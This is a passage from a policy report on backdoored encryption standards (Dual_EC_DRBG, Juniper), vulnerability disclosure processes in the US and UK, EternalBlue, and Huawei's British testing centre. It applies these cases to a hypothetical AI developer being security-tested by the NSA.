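In September 2013 the New York Times, the Guardian and ProPublica published reports based on documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. One document was a budget request for a programme that cost about $250 million a year. It listed the programme's aims, which included influencing "policies, standards and specification for commercial public key technologies" and inserting vulnerabilities into commercial encryption. The published pages didn't name Dual_EC_DRBG. But the Times reported that internal NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness the Microsoft researchers found, and that the agency had eventually become the standard's only editor. The Times described those memos but didn't publish them.

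Within days NIST advised everyone to stop using the generator, and RSA soon gave its customers the same advice. In December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million under a contract that made Dual_EC_DRBG the default in BSAFE. That was more than a third of what the relevant division had earned in the previous year. RSA denied ever entering a contract with the intention of weakening its products. The payment doesn't contradict this denial, since RSA may have taken the money and trusted the NSA's advice. RSA knew that the NSA protected American systems as well as spying, and in 2004 it had little reason to suspect the defensive side of the agency.

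Reuters also reported, citing an official familiar with the process, that the NSA won NIST's approval by pointing to the generator's early use inside the government as a reason to standardise it. The argument was circular, because that use came from the same government whose agency wanted the standard.

### What an attack costs

*On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations* (2014), by Stephen Checkoway and colleagues, measured how useful a backdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG would be against real traffic. TLS is the protocol that protects connections to websites. At the start of a connection, each side sends some random bytes unencrypted, and these are what an attacker needs to recover the generator's state.

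The researchers took several widely used programs and replaced the official points with their own, for which they knew d. They timed the attack on a cluster of 16 processors. It broke the C-language version of RSA's BSAFE in a few seconds, because that version sent out long unbroken stretches of the generator's output. The attack took about an hour on the Java version and on Microsoft's Windows library, and a variant of the Windows attack took about three hours. OpenSSL, a free library, mixed in additional data that could make the attack require much more computation. It also had a bug that stopped the generator from working, which suggests that hardly anyone had tried to use it there.

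Small engineering choices affected how hard the backdoor was to exploit. The Java version of BSAFE contained code for "Extended Random", an optional addition to TLS that would have sent more random bytes unencrypted. An NSA employee co-wrote the proposal for it. The addition offered little obvious benefit to users, but would have made an attack on that software tens of thousands of times faster. RSA had switched it off by default. The proposal could have had an innocent purpose, but it shows that advice on a minor setting can matter as much as the choice of cipher.

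The researchers didn't have the official d, so none of their experiments broke traffic that used the official points. They did prove that anyone who has that d could decrypt a great many connections with modest equipment.

### Juniper's firewalls and the second Q

In December 2015 Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, announced that it had found unauthorised code in ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen firewalls. One change let an outsider log in with a hidden password. Another let an eavesdropper decrypt traffic on the firewalls' virtual private networks, the encrypted links that organisations use to connect their offices.

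Checkoway and colleagues reverse-engineered ScreenOS, the software in Juniper's firewalls, in *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (2016). Juniper had added Dual_EC_DRBG to ScreenOS in 2008, using its own value for the constant Q instead of the standard one. In 2013 it said its products were safe because ScreenOS passed the output through a second generator before using it. The researchers found that a programming error made ScreenOS skip the second generator, so the firewalls sent out raw Dual_EC_DRBG output. The 2008 release also lengthened one of the random values that a firewall sends unencrypted from 20 bytes to 32, about the length the attack requires. Nobody has shown whether these changes were deliberate.

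Then, in 2012, intruders replaced Juniper's Q with another. The program already had the structure they needed, so they could change this one constant instead of adding a suspicious new function or breaking the encryption. They presumably chose the new Q so that they knew the matching d. Customers ran the altered software for about three years without noticing. The researchers built firmware with a Q of their own and showed that recording a single connection could be enough to recover its keys.

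In 2020 Reuters reported that Juniper had told members of Congress that an unnamed national government had converted the mechanism. Bloomberg reported in 2021 that investigators had linked the change to Chinese hackers, though Juniper hasn't publicly confirmed this. Staff of Senator Ron Wyden said that the NSA had told them in 2018 about a "lessons learned" report on the affair, and that the agency later said it couldn't find the report.

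Juniper's experience shows that keeping a backdoor's key secret doesn't make the backdoor safe, contrary to what supporters of government access sometimes argue. An intruder who can alter the product can replace the owner's key with their own. Dual_EC_DRBG had this weakness even though it is about as good a design of this kind as one could hope for, since even someone who reads the whole standard can't calculate d. For an AI company, a recovery key that an agency recommends would carry the same risk, whether or not the agency ever used it.

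### Did the NSA know d?

The mathematics proves that whoever made the points could have known d. Records show that the NSA promoted the generator and, if the 2004 email is accurate, opposed a verifiable method for choosing Q. Experiments show that the backdoor would have worked in real products. The claim that the NSA had d and used it is an inference, because no published document contains d and nobody has identified a message that the agency decrypted with it.

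The inference is still strong. If Q was the public key for some private key, as the email says, somebody once held a number from which d can be calculated in one simple step, and the remaining question is whether they kept it. The NSA could have produced the points on an isolated machine and destroyed the private number, but it has never offered evidence of this, and it's hard to see why an agency that intended to do so would reject a method that made the precaution unnecessary. The Times's account of the memos also supports the inference, as does the payment to RSA, although the payment is also consistent with a sincere wish to spread a generator the government already used.

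The NSA has admitted only a mistake of judgement. Michael Wertheimer, then its director of research, wrote in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society* in 2015 that the agency should have stopped supporting the generator as soon as researchers showed that a trapdoor was possible. He called the failure regrettable but did not say whether the agency knew d. A company deciding how far to trust the NSA's advice doesn't really need to know, because the agency had a reason to want the weakness, had the opportunity to create it, and turned down an easy way to reassure everyone else.

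### What NIST changed

NIST opened a review of how it makes cryptographic standards in November 2013. In July 2014, an outside panel that included the cryptographer Ronald Rivest and the internet pioneer Vint Cerf found that NIST had relied too heavily on the NSA and needed more cryptographers of its own. The panel said NIST could keep asking the NSA for advice but had to be able to judge that advice and reject it. A separate presidential review group had urged the government not to undermine encryption standards and proposed splitting the NSA.

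NIST removed Dual_EC_DRBG from its draft standard in April 2014 and from the final version in June 2015. In 2016 it adopted written principles for its work, including openness, public comment and acknowledging the NSA's contributions. It also relies more on open competitions, in which researchers around the world try to break one another's proposals. NIST had already chosen the encryption standard AES that way in 2001, and used a similar process for the post-quantum standards it issued in 2024, which should resist attacks by future quantum computers.

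These reforms deal with the right problem, because Kelsey had asked the right question in 2004 and NIST published the standard anyway. An institution needs both the skill to notice a suspicious design and the standing to refuse it. But NIST made the reforms itself and could relax them, and federal law still directs it to consult the NSA. Openness also works better for standards than for security assessments, whose findings have to stay secret.

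### When the NSA's secret advice was good

The history of DES, the American encryption standard of 1977, makes it harder to conclude that unexplained NSA advice is always meant to weaken security. IBM designed the cipher, and the NSA reviewed it before publication. DES depends on eight small lookup tables, called S-boxes, that replace one group of bits with another. The designers didn't explain how they chose the numbers in these tables, and critics suspected a backdoor for years.

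In 1990 two Israeli cryptographers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published a method called differential cryptanalysis. An attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, and uses the differences between the results to learn about the key. The method broke several other ciphers easily, but DES held up surprisingly well, and Biham and Shamir found that replacing its tables with random ones would have made it much weaker. In 1994 Don Coppersmith of IBM explained that his team had known about the attack in 1974 and had designed the tables to resist it. They kept it secret after discussions with the NSA, which wanted to prevent others from learning the technique.

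It is unclear how much of this credit belongs to the NSA. A declassified history of the agency says it worked with IBM to strengthen the tables, while one of IBM's project leaders insisted that the company had designed the cipher itself. The tables gave no special protection against linear cryptanalysis, an attack that became public in 1993. Still, the NSA reviewed the tables, saw that they protected against a secret attack, and accepted them, whereas an agency interested only in weak ciphers would have had them changed.

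According to the same history, however, IBM wanted a 64-bit key and the NSA wanted 48 bits, and they settled on 56. Shortening the key makes it easier to try every possibility, which first benefits the organisation with the most computing power. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman objected in 1977 that a machine costing about $20 million could find a key in a day. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a key in 56 hours.

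With DES, the NSA protected Americans from a clever attack by outsiders while keeping an expensive attack within its own reach. The weakness in the key was visible, so Diffie and Hellman could count the bits, estimate the cost of an attack and argue about it in public, and worried users could encrypt three times with different keys. Users of Dual_EC_DRBG could tell that a secret number d existed, but they could not find out whether anyone knew it.

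### How far the comparison with an assessor goes

An agency that assesses an AI company doesn't own the company or write its code, so it has far less control than the CIA and BND had over Crypto AG. As owners, they could replace a sound design with a weak one and remove an engineer who objected. A frontier developer can also employ excellent cryptographers to look for weaknesses, whereas many of Crypto AG's customers couldn't check what they bought. The NSA has also known since the Juniper affair that intruders can exploit such a weakness themselves.

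The NSA influenced RSA's and Juniper's products without writing their code. It recommended a design, and the standard and the certification rules then gave companies a reason to adopt it. An assessor can have a similar influence. In its report, it tells the company which equipment to trust and how to repair what the team broke, and a baseline it sets for one company may become a condition of contracts with others. The NSA already has some of this influence through its 2026 role in setting thresholds and issuing guidance. A company that has just failed a test is in a poor position to argue with the agency about the remedy, much like the Argentine navy when it accepted its repaired machines.

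The DES case suggests how a company might handle such advice. The company can check for itself that a longer key is stronger or that a storage system has no outside connection, and it loses nothing by following an interested agency's advice on such points. It should be more careful when the advice involves a constant of unknown origin, a particular supplier, a closed device or a recovery key. It can ask how the agency arrived at the recommendation and have cryptographers with no tie to the agency examine it. It can also choose its own constants by a method anyone can repeat. If the agency says its reason is classified, the company may still be right to follow the advice, since the secret reason for the DES tables was sound. In that case, it should prefer a change that adds to its existing protection over one that replaces it.

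Inspection of this kind would probably have caught Dual_EC_DRBG, because its two points were published and anyone could question them. Inspection does not protect against an assessor that finds a real flaw and does not report it.

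## The vulnerabilities equities process and flaws found in a company

Since about 2010, the US government has used the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) to decide whether to report unknown software flaws found by its agencies, and no agency is supposed to make that decision alone. The White House released the current charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), on 15 November 2017. Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017) presents the release as a response to demands for openness, which had grown after a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked NSA attack tools.

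The charter presumes that agencies will report flaws unless the government has an "overriding interest" in using them for intelligence, law enforcement or national security. Rob Joyce, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator and previously head of the NSA's hacking unit, defended keeping some flaws secret. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017) quotes him arguing that the government needs them against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked." The charter is presidential policy, so a president can rewrite it without Congress, though no later version appears to be public.

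### From submission to decision

A flaw has to enter the process if it is newly discovered and not publicly known. Under the charter's definitions, a flaw becomes publicly known as soon as the product's maker is aware of it, even if no customer is. The steps are:

1. The agency that found the flaw sends it to the VEP's secretariat "as soon as is practicable", with a description, the affected products and a recommendation to disclose or restrict it.
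2. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day.
3. Any agency with a stake in the matter has five business days to accept or oppose the recommendation.
4. If agencies disagree, their experts have seven business days to look for a consensus.
5. If they fail, the Equities Review Board takes up the case. It meets monthly, or sooner in an emergency, and votes if it can't agree.
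6. An agency that loses the vote can take the dispute up through the National Security Council.
7. If the decision is to disclose, the agency that found the flaw normally tells the maker, within seven business days where possible.

Ten bodies have seats on the board: the Office of Management and Budget, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the CIA, and the departments of the Treasury, State, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense and Commerce. The Defense Department's seat covers both the offensive and defensive sides of the NSA, as well as Cyber Command. Several of these departments have no use for hacking tools and have good reasons to want secure software. But the intelligence and investigative agencies usually know the most about a flaw, because they usually found it.

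The NSA is also the secretariat, so it receives the submissions, circulates them, keeps the records and writes the annual report. Ari Schwartz and Rob Knake, who had both worked on cybersecurity in the Obama White House, proposed in 2016 to move this job to the Department of Homeland Security, but the 2017 charter left it with the NSA. The job carries no extra vote, but it lets the NSA learn of every flaw another agency submits. Choosing a civilian tester therefore would not keep a zero-day from the NSA. If a team from CISA found one at an AI company and submitted it, the NSA would receive the description first.

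The agencies consider four sets of factors. The defensive ones are how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much harm it could do, and whether users would install a patch. The agencies weigh these against the flaw's value for intelligence, military operations or police work, including whether another method would work as well. They also consider how the government's relations with industry and with other countries would change if its knowledge of the flaw were revealed. The charter assigns no weights to these factors, so outsiders can't work out what the board would decide in a given case.

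The board also has options between full disclosure and silence. It can have agencies advise certain organisations on protecting themselves without describing the flaw, limit how the government uses the flaw, secretly tell American and allied agencies about it, or inform the maker indirectly. If the board restricts a flaw, it must review the decision every year.

### What falls outside the process

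Four kinds of weakness never reach the board:

- a device that someone has configured badly, giving up security for availability, ease of use or resilience;
- misuse of a device's ordinary features to make it work in a non-standard way;
- misuse of engineering and configuration tools or scripts to change what a device can do;
- the discovery that a device or system has no security features by design.

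These exclusions make sense in a process for deciding whether to tell a manufacturer about a flaw, because a manufacturer can't patch a customer's bad settings. But they matter a great deal in a security assessment, where bad settings are among the most common findings. The 2023 advisory from the NSA and CISA was about such mistakes.

The charter also makes exceptions for "partner agreements and sensitive operations". An agency holding such a flaw keeps its own list and reports to the board's chair, while the other members learn only how many such flaws each agency has. A classified annex defines the two categories. An agreement can block a review, as happened in 2016 after the FBI paid an outside party to unlock the iPhone of one of the San Bernardino attackers. The bureau said it had not bought the technical details of the method, so it had nothing to submit. For this reason, Schwartz and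 Knake wanted to bar agencies from signing nondisclosure agreements about flaws.

### Two flaws at Larkfield

Suppose an NSA team testing Larkfield, the invented developer, finds two flaws. The first is a zero-day in virtualisation software, which lets one physical computer run several separate "virtual" machines. The flaw lets a program break out of its virtual machine and take over the computer underneath. Thousands of other organisations run the same software. The second flaw is a hastily set up access role in Larkfield's cloud account that lets any contractor's account read the storage where Larkfield keeps its weights.

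| | Virtualisation zero-day | Badly set access role |
|---|---|---|
| Does the VEP apply? | Yes, unless an exception removes it | No, because it is a misconfiguration |
| Who decides whether to report it? | The agencies, through the board if they disagree | The NSA alone |
| Who hears about it if the answer is yes? | The software's maker | Nobody, unless the contract requires a report |
| What would the contract have to add? | Early protection for Larkfield, a ban on use, and freedom to tell the maker | A duty to report everything, with a deadline |

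If the agencies disagree, the maker might not hear about the zero-day for about two months. Notification, responses and discussions can take 13 business days, the next board meeting may be a month away, and telling the maker may take seven more business days. An appeal, or any delay before the NSA submits the flaw, would add to that. A decision to disclose might not help Larkfield straight away, because the charter directs the agency to tell the maker rather than the organisation where it found the flaw. Larkfield might first hear of the problem when the patch came out.

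A contract could close much of this gap. The NSA could promise to submit the flaw within a few days and to recommend disclosure, although it couldn't promise how the other agencies would vote. It could agree not to use the flaw elsewhere during the review. It could also tell Larkfield at once to move the weights onto machines that run nothing else, which would protect the company without revealing the flaw's details.

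Larkfield's lawyers will want a confidentiality clause that requires the NSA to keep everything it learns secret, but a clause that broad might count as a partner agreement and take the zero-day out of the normal process. The contract should therefore state that nothing in it restricts the disclosure of flaws in other companies' products. It should also leave Larkfield free to report whatever its own staff find in the exercise logs. If they recognise the break-out and tell the software's maker, the flaw counts as publicly known and the government no longer has to decide whether to disclose it.

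Only the contract can cover the access role. It would need to require the team to report every weakness it finds or uses, including bad settings, and to report the dangerous ones within a day or so. Without such a clause, the NSA could leave the role out of its report without breaking any rule in the charter, and keep a way to reach the weights that no other agency had considered. The contract would also need to forbid the agency from using the role after the test. Larkfield could fix the problem in minutes without waiting for a patch, so the team would have no reason to delay reporting it.

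An agency testing how well a model can hack may also see it find a zero-day in real software. The charter applies whenever the government "obtains knowledge" of a new flaw, so the flaw should go through the process whether a person or a model found it. The published part of the 2026 arrangements for model testing doesn't mention this.

### What the published numbers leave out

In 2015, the NSA said it had historically disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review and affected products made or used in the United States. It said makers had already fixed some of the rest, and it had withheld others for national security reasons.

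The 91% figure doesn't measure how serious the flaws were, and the most valuable ones could all be in the remaining 9%. It excludes flaws that skipped the review and flaws in products that Americans neither make nor use. It also ignores timing, so a flaw that the NSA exploited for three years and then reported would count as disclosed. Reuters reported in November 2015, citing current and former officials, that the agency often used flaws in its own operations before disclosing them.

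The government's first public annual count covers the fiscal year that ended in September 2023 and reports 39 disclosures. Agencies had submitted 29 of those flaws that year, and the government had earlier decided to keep the other ten secret, which suggests that the yearly reviews sometimes change a decision. But the report omits the number of flaws the government kept secret, so outsiders can't calculate a disclosure rate to compare with the NSA's 91%. A law passed in December 2019 requires the government to give Congress fuller figures, but only the number of disclosures and the number of those flaws with known patches must be unclassified. No count for a later year appears to be public.

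The danger of keeping a flaw secret depends largely on how soon someone else will find it. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied this in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), using more than 200 zero-day exploits that a private research group had collected between 2002 and 2016. On average, the flaws became public 6.9 years after they were first discovered. A quarter lasted less than 18 months, and another quarter more than nine and a half years. They estimated that outsiders would find and disclose about 5.7% of a given stockpile within a year.

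*Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, gave a much higher figure the same year. It examined more than 4,000 reported flaws, mostly in browsers and Android phone software, and estimated that someone else finds 15 to 20% of such flaws within a year, compared with about 6% in RAND's estimate. RAND's flaws came from people who chose their targets and kept their findings secret, while Herr and his colleagues studied popular products that many researchers were already searching. The virtualisation flaw at Larkfield could resemble either sample. Neither study could count flaws that foreign agencies found and kept secret, so both estimates may be too low.

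### EternalBlue

EternalBlue was an NSA tool that exploited a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files and printers over a network. It let an attacker take over an unpatched computer without a password or any mistake by the user. The Washington Post reported in May 2017, citing former officials, that the agency had used the tool for more than five years. Officials had discussed whether the flaw was too dangerous to keep from Microsoft, but they kept it secret.

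The Shadow Brokers then obtained the tool. According to the Post, the NSA warned Microsoft after learning of the loss, and Microsoft released a patch in March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue in April. In May, the WannaCry ransomware, which the United States blamed on North Korea, used it to spread to computers in about 150 countries and disrupted hospitals across England. NotPetya, which the United States attributed to the Russian military, followed in June and caused about $10 billion in damage, according to a White House assessment. Both attacks spread rapidly through the flaw in Windows (Flashpoint, 2017).

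The NSA got years of intelligence from EternalBlue, and the victims had two months to install the patch before WannaCry struck. But if Microsoft had fixed the flaw in 2012, far fewer vulnerable machines would have been left by 2017. Estimates of how often others rediscover a flaw don't cover this case, because the Shadow Brokers got a finished tool and didn't need to find the flaw themselves. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese hacking group had been using versions of related NSA tools since March 2016, a year before the leak. Symantec thought the group might have copied them after observing an attack. An agency that uses a zero-day against an AI company during a test risks having it copied in the same way if a foreign spy is already watching the network.

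The NSA has not disclosed whether EternalBlue went through the equities process, so the case doesn't prove that the board would make the same choice today. But it shows why a promise to keep a flaw secret may not be enough for Larkfield, because the agency has to protect both the flaw and its notes on how to use it for as long as anyone runs the vulnerable product.

### Britain's process

GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, published its own equities process in November 2018. Its default is also to disclose flaws. A panel of technical experts from the intelligence agencies and from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), GCHQ's defensive arm, considers each flaw first. If the panel can't agree, the case goes to an Equity Board with members from other parts of government. An oversight committee chaired by the head of the NCSC supervises the process. At least once a year, GCHQ reviews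 each decision to keep a flaw secret.

The British exemptions differ somewhat from the American ones. GCHQ leaves out flaws in products that are insecure by design or that the maker no longer supports. It also leaves out flaws that a partner country has already considered in a similar way and then shared. If the NSA decided to keep the virtualisation flaw secret and passed it to GCHQ, British officials would therefore have no duty to consider it again, even if British companies depended on the product.

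Britain gives the head of its defensive agency a stronger position than anyone on the defensive side of the American process, but that person works for GCHQ, while the American board includes several departments that don't answer to an intelligence chief. Britain also has an outside check that the American charter lacks. Since 2022, regulations have required the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge with access to secret files, to keep GCHQ's use of the process under review. This seems better for a company that will never see the files itself, though the commissioner can't reveal much to the public, and GCHQ doesn't publish how many flaws it keeps.

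### AI-driven bug finding and the clearinghouse

All of these rules date from a time when skilled people found flaws slowly. AI models now find them much faster. Officials say, for example, that Mythos found flaws in sensitive government systems within hours. A Wall Street Journal report, carried in the Hindustan Times as *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, calls 2026 a year of "unprecedented cyberattacks, outages and patching".

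Nobody appears to have repeated the 2017 studies with data from 2026, but their estimates of rediscovery are now probably too low for widely used software. If several developers and governments run similar models over the same code, they will tend to find the same flaws, so a flaw will stay secret for less time. New flaws are also easier to find, so an agency loses less by giving one up. Both changes strengthen the case for disclosure. But attackers can locate a flaw by comparing its patch with the old code, so each disclosure gives them a new target when makers release patches faster than customers install them.

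The vulnerabilities equities process would struggle if agencies' models found hundreds of flaws in a week. It has ten participating bodies, several rounds of consultation and a monthly meeting, and it produced 39 disclosures in a year. With so many flaws to handle, officials would be tempted to sort them automatically or to change the definitions so that fewer qualify for review. The government has announced no change to the process's charter to address this.

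The US government has created a second channel for handling software flaws, alongside the vulnerabilities equities process. Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury 30 days from 2 June 2026 to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with AI companies and the operators of critical infrastructure. Participation is voluntary. The clearinghouse is supposed to stop organisations from duplicating one another's scans for software flaws, find and verify flaws, and coordinate which get fixed first and how the patches reach users.

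The Treasury leads the clearinghouse but must consult the NSA director, the head of CISA and the National Cyber Director in setting it up. A civilian lead whose stated job is to get flaws fixed suits companies better than a board that weighs fixing flaws against using them to spy. But the order doesn't mention the equities process or specify whether the NSA may see a reported flaw before the patch is ready. If it may, the clearinghouse could give the agency a steady supply of usable flaws that companies reported in order to get them fixed. China makes such early access compulsory by requiring companies to report flaws in their products to the government within 48 hours. The American scheme is voluntary, and before joining, companies would be wise to ask for a written ban on operational use of the flaws they report. Other laws also limit what agencies may do with security information that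 companies share.

### The encryption weaknesses of December 2026

The disclosures that AI companies made to the government late in 2026 raised the same conflict on a larger scale, because they concerned encryption. First, in late November, people online speculated that AI had broken important ciphers, and researchers set up a Cryptography Incident Review Group to assess such claims. Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, found no public evidence of a practical break.

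On 30 November Anthropic published research on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of NIST's post-quantum standards. The research described an attack that a quantum computer might one day use even against these methods. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that Anthropic had first shown the work to the review group and the government. The company said the results had no practical consequences for today's systems but lowered its long-term confidence in that kind of lattice.

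Two days later, in the joint statement, the NSA and two other offices saw no immediate and widespread threat. In its own release the same day, the NSA described the companies' discoveries, together with progress in quantum computing, as "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information." These statements are hard to reconcile. Both can be true if the discoveries are progress toward breaking such systems but do not yet break them, but the NSA did not explain this in either text.

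OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Apple and other companies added to the alarm by urging everyone to move to post-quantum encryption as soon as possible. The Korea Times' *Big Tech sounds encryption alarm as AI fuels cryptosecurity fears* (2026) quotes Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, as saying he had been "briefed on something" and couldn't give all the details. He advised people to assume that RSA and elliptic-curve encryption, which protect most internet traffic, could be vulnerable. Bitcoin fell to a two-year low. The experts interviewed in Geller's *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but also thought businesses should upgrade quickly.

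The NSA's codebreakers could use such a discovery even on messages they already hold. The agency warned that adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read later, and CBS News notes that American agencies do the same. Upgrading protects only new messages, so the NSA could urge Americans to upgrade and still use the weakness on its archive of foreign traffic. It could also read the current messages of any government that was slow to upgrade. Keeping the details secret preserves this advantage and gives ordinary users time to upgrade before criminals learn the method. Outsiders can't tell which reason matters more to the agency.

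The NSA's public actions were mostly defensive. In its guidance, it told the operators of national security systems to remove several unapproved encryption methods, including some widely used for websites, software signatures and cryptocurrencies. Matishak and Martin point out that the NSA doesn't describe any of these methods as broken in the guidance, and that it accepts larger versions of older methods, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys, as a stopgap. Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* lists further steps, including taking inventory of every place where a system depends on vulnerable encryption and planning to replace hardware that can't be updated. An executive order from June had already set deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems and 2035 for the rest.

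It seems unlikely that the NSA is pushing people towards lattice methods because it can break them, though Dual_EC_DRBG might raise that suspicion. The backdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG required a secret number, but anyone who found a general weakness in lattices could exploit it, including China, and the NSA is telling the operators of America's own secret networks to rely on these methods. NIST also chose them in an open competition. A company that is still worried can combine a lattice method with an established one, so that an attacker has to break both.

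An American official told the Wall Street Journal that the NSA's warning concerned a different discovery from the one Anthropic published, but wouldn't name the companies responsible. Nobody has explained how close the work comes to a usable attack, or established whether the NSA already knew of the weakness. The government hasn't disclosed whether the equities board considered it. Under a special rule in the charter, other agencies must report flaws in NSA-approved encryption to the NSA, which submits them to the process. That rule may not apply here, since the NSA has not approved the methods in the guidance for national security systems.

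IRIB News, the news service of Iran's state broadcaster, reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop their codebreaking research or confine it to small supervised groups, and attributed the story to the New York Times and the Financial Times. This is weak evidence, because the summary is second-hand and Iran has an interest in portraying the NSA this way. If the NSA did make the request, it could have been a sensible way to keep a dangerous method from spreading, an attempt to stop outsiders from catching up with the agency's own codebreakers, or both.

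The AI companies in this episode had made the discoveries themselves, an advantage Larkfield wouldn't have in a security assessment. The NSA therefore couldn't hide the weaknesses by staying silent, and Anthropic could take its own findings to independent cryptographers. When a government team finds a flaw inside a company's network, the team may be the only one that knows about it.

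## State reviews of foreign products: Huawei in Britain, Western software in China and Russia

A company depends less on a government team's honesty if the team tests on the company's premises, under written rules, and the company's own engineers receive the results. Britain, China and Russia have all reviewed foreign technology under some version of this arrangement. Their reviewers examined products rather than a company's own defences, but the companies still had to worry about who else would learn of the flaws.

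### Huawei's testing centre in Banbury

In 2005 BT, Britain's largest telecoms operator, signed a contract with the Chinese equipment maker Huawei. Officials had known of Huawei's interest since 2003 but did not tell ministers about the security question until 2006. British intelligence warned that China might exploit weaknesses in the equipment to intercept or disrupt traffic. As Huawei won more British customers, the government suggested a testing centre, and the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010.

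Huawei paid for the centre and employed the testers. According to the Intelligence and Security Committee's *Foreign involvement in the Critical National Infrastructure* (2013), the centre had 22 staff in January 2013, all British and all subject to government vetting. The director, a former deputy director of GCHQ, controlled the budget and hiring and was the only person at the centre who reported to managers in China.

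To do the job properly, the testers needed the source code, the readable form of a program, for both the individual products and the platform they ran on. Huawei only began releasing both in March 2012, more than a year after the centre opened. Telecoms operators could also choose whether to use the centre, and two of the five that bought Huawei equipment didn't.

The committee, which oversees the intelligence agencies for Parliament, had assumed that Huawei funded the centre and GCHQ ran it. When members learned that Huawei also ran it, they called this a "self-policing arrangement" that was unlikely to provide enough assurance, and recommended that GCHQ employ the staff. GCHQ replied that Huawei employees could influence the company's engineers better than outsiders could, and could see its internal database of defects. The committee accepted that this might lead to better engineering,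 but pointed out that it did nothing to protect Britain from weaknesses planted on purpose.

Kim Darroch, the National Security Adviser, reviewed the centre later that year. The UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013) summarises his conclusion that the centre's staff should remain Huawei employees. Huawei had nondisclosure agreements with hundreds of suppliers, which would have made it harder to show the suppliers' code to outsiders. Darroch also worried that taxpayers might become liable if GCHQ placed itself between Huawei and its customers. But he wanted GCHQ to lead senior appointments, which it could previously only veto through vetting, and he proposed an oversight board and a yearly audit.

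### An audit in one direction

The board began work in 2014. A senior GCHQ official chaired it until the head of the NCSC, GCHQ's defensive arm, took over. A Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members came from government departments, Huawei, the testing centre and telecoms operators. The board worked by consensus, but GCHQ decided if members disagreed. The NCSC alone decided which products mattered to national security.

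Each year the board hired the accounting firm Ernst & Young to check whether the centre could operate independently of Huawei's headquarters. The auditors held the same high-level clearance as the testers. They examined budgets, hiring, purchasing, the choice of products, the reporting of results and Huawei's cooperation. Huawei had 30 days to deliver source code the centre requested and 12 weeks to deliver hardware, so the auditors could detect stalling by comparing dates. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019*, the auditors' only formal finding for 2018 was that Huawei sometimes missed these deadlines.

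No published audit examined whether the centre was independent of GCHQ, and it plainly wasn't. GCHQ vetted the staff, led the senior appointments, assessed the centre's technical competence and directed its research into new testing tools. The board's terms put that research outside its remit. The auditors also had instructions not to examine who could enter the building or its computer systems. These limits made sense for an audit meant to reassure Britain about Huawei, but the audit gave Huawei no assurance that GCHQ's hackers weren't using the centre's discoveries.

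Huawei had some protection because the centre sent its findings to the telecoms operators and Huawei's engineers as well as to the NCSC, so GCHQ couldn't keep them from the company. GCHQ could still have exploited a flaw before everyone installed the repair. According to the Intelligence and Security Committee, GCHQ also did further technical work to build on the centre's findings. The rest of that passage is redacted in the committee's published report.

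### What the testers found

The board's 2018 report was the first that couldn't confirm that Britain had the risks under control (Telecoms Tech News, 2019). The next report explained why in unusual detail. In 2018 the centre had completed 39 product evaluations and told operators about several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems, including basic mistakes such as leaving default passwords in place.

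An older version of the software for a 4G base station, for example, contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, the free encryption library, in four different versions. A newer release had only six copies but still appeared to contain ten publicly known flaws, some of them public since 2006. The testers also found lines of code that redefined a safe memory-copying function as an unsafe one. Anyone reading the rest of the program would see the safe function's name and assume the programmers had followed the rules.

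The NCSC found part of this problem by choosing for itself which component to check. During a visit to Shanghai in June 2018, Huawei presented its process for managing software components, with evidence that its engineers followed it. NCSC staff then picked OpenSSL, had searches run on the live development database, and found that Huawei allowed its products to use an unmanageable number of OpenSSL versions, including some with known flaws.

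A more basic difficulty was proving that the source code reviewed in Banbury matched the software running in British networks. Devices run a binary, a machine-readable file that engineers build from source code. The testers wanted to build each product from the source themselves and check that the result was equivalent to the binary in use, but Huawei's build process was too disorderly for them to do this at any useful scale. The networks might therefore have been running different code from what the testers reviewed.

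The NCSC didn't believe that the Chinese state had caused the defects, but that judgement covers only the ones the testers found. GCHQ had told the committee in 2008 that nobody could search more than a million lines of code and be confident of finding everything. A skilled saboteur would also try to make a backdoor look like a careless mistake.

The reports partly answer the committee's objection. People on Huawei's payroll wrote findings that damaged its reputation around the world, so working for the company doesn't seem to have silenced them. Vetting, a director with his own budget and a board that published its conclusions probably helped. But the committee had also worried about deliberate backdoors, and the results can't show whether the centre would have caught one.

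The HCSEC Oversight Board's 2020 report still offered only limited assurance, according to Digital Watch's *UK Huawei Oversight Board issues annual report*. The board's *Annual Report 2021* says Huawei fixed every vulnerability HCSEC reported in 2020 and provided eight product builds that testers could match to their source code, but it found no overall improvement in software quality.

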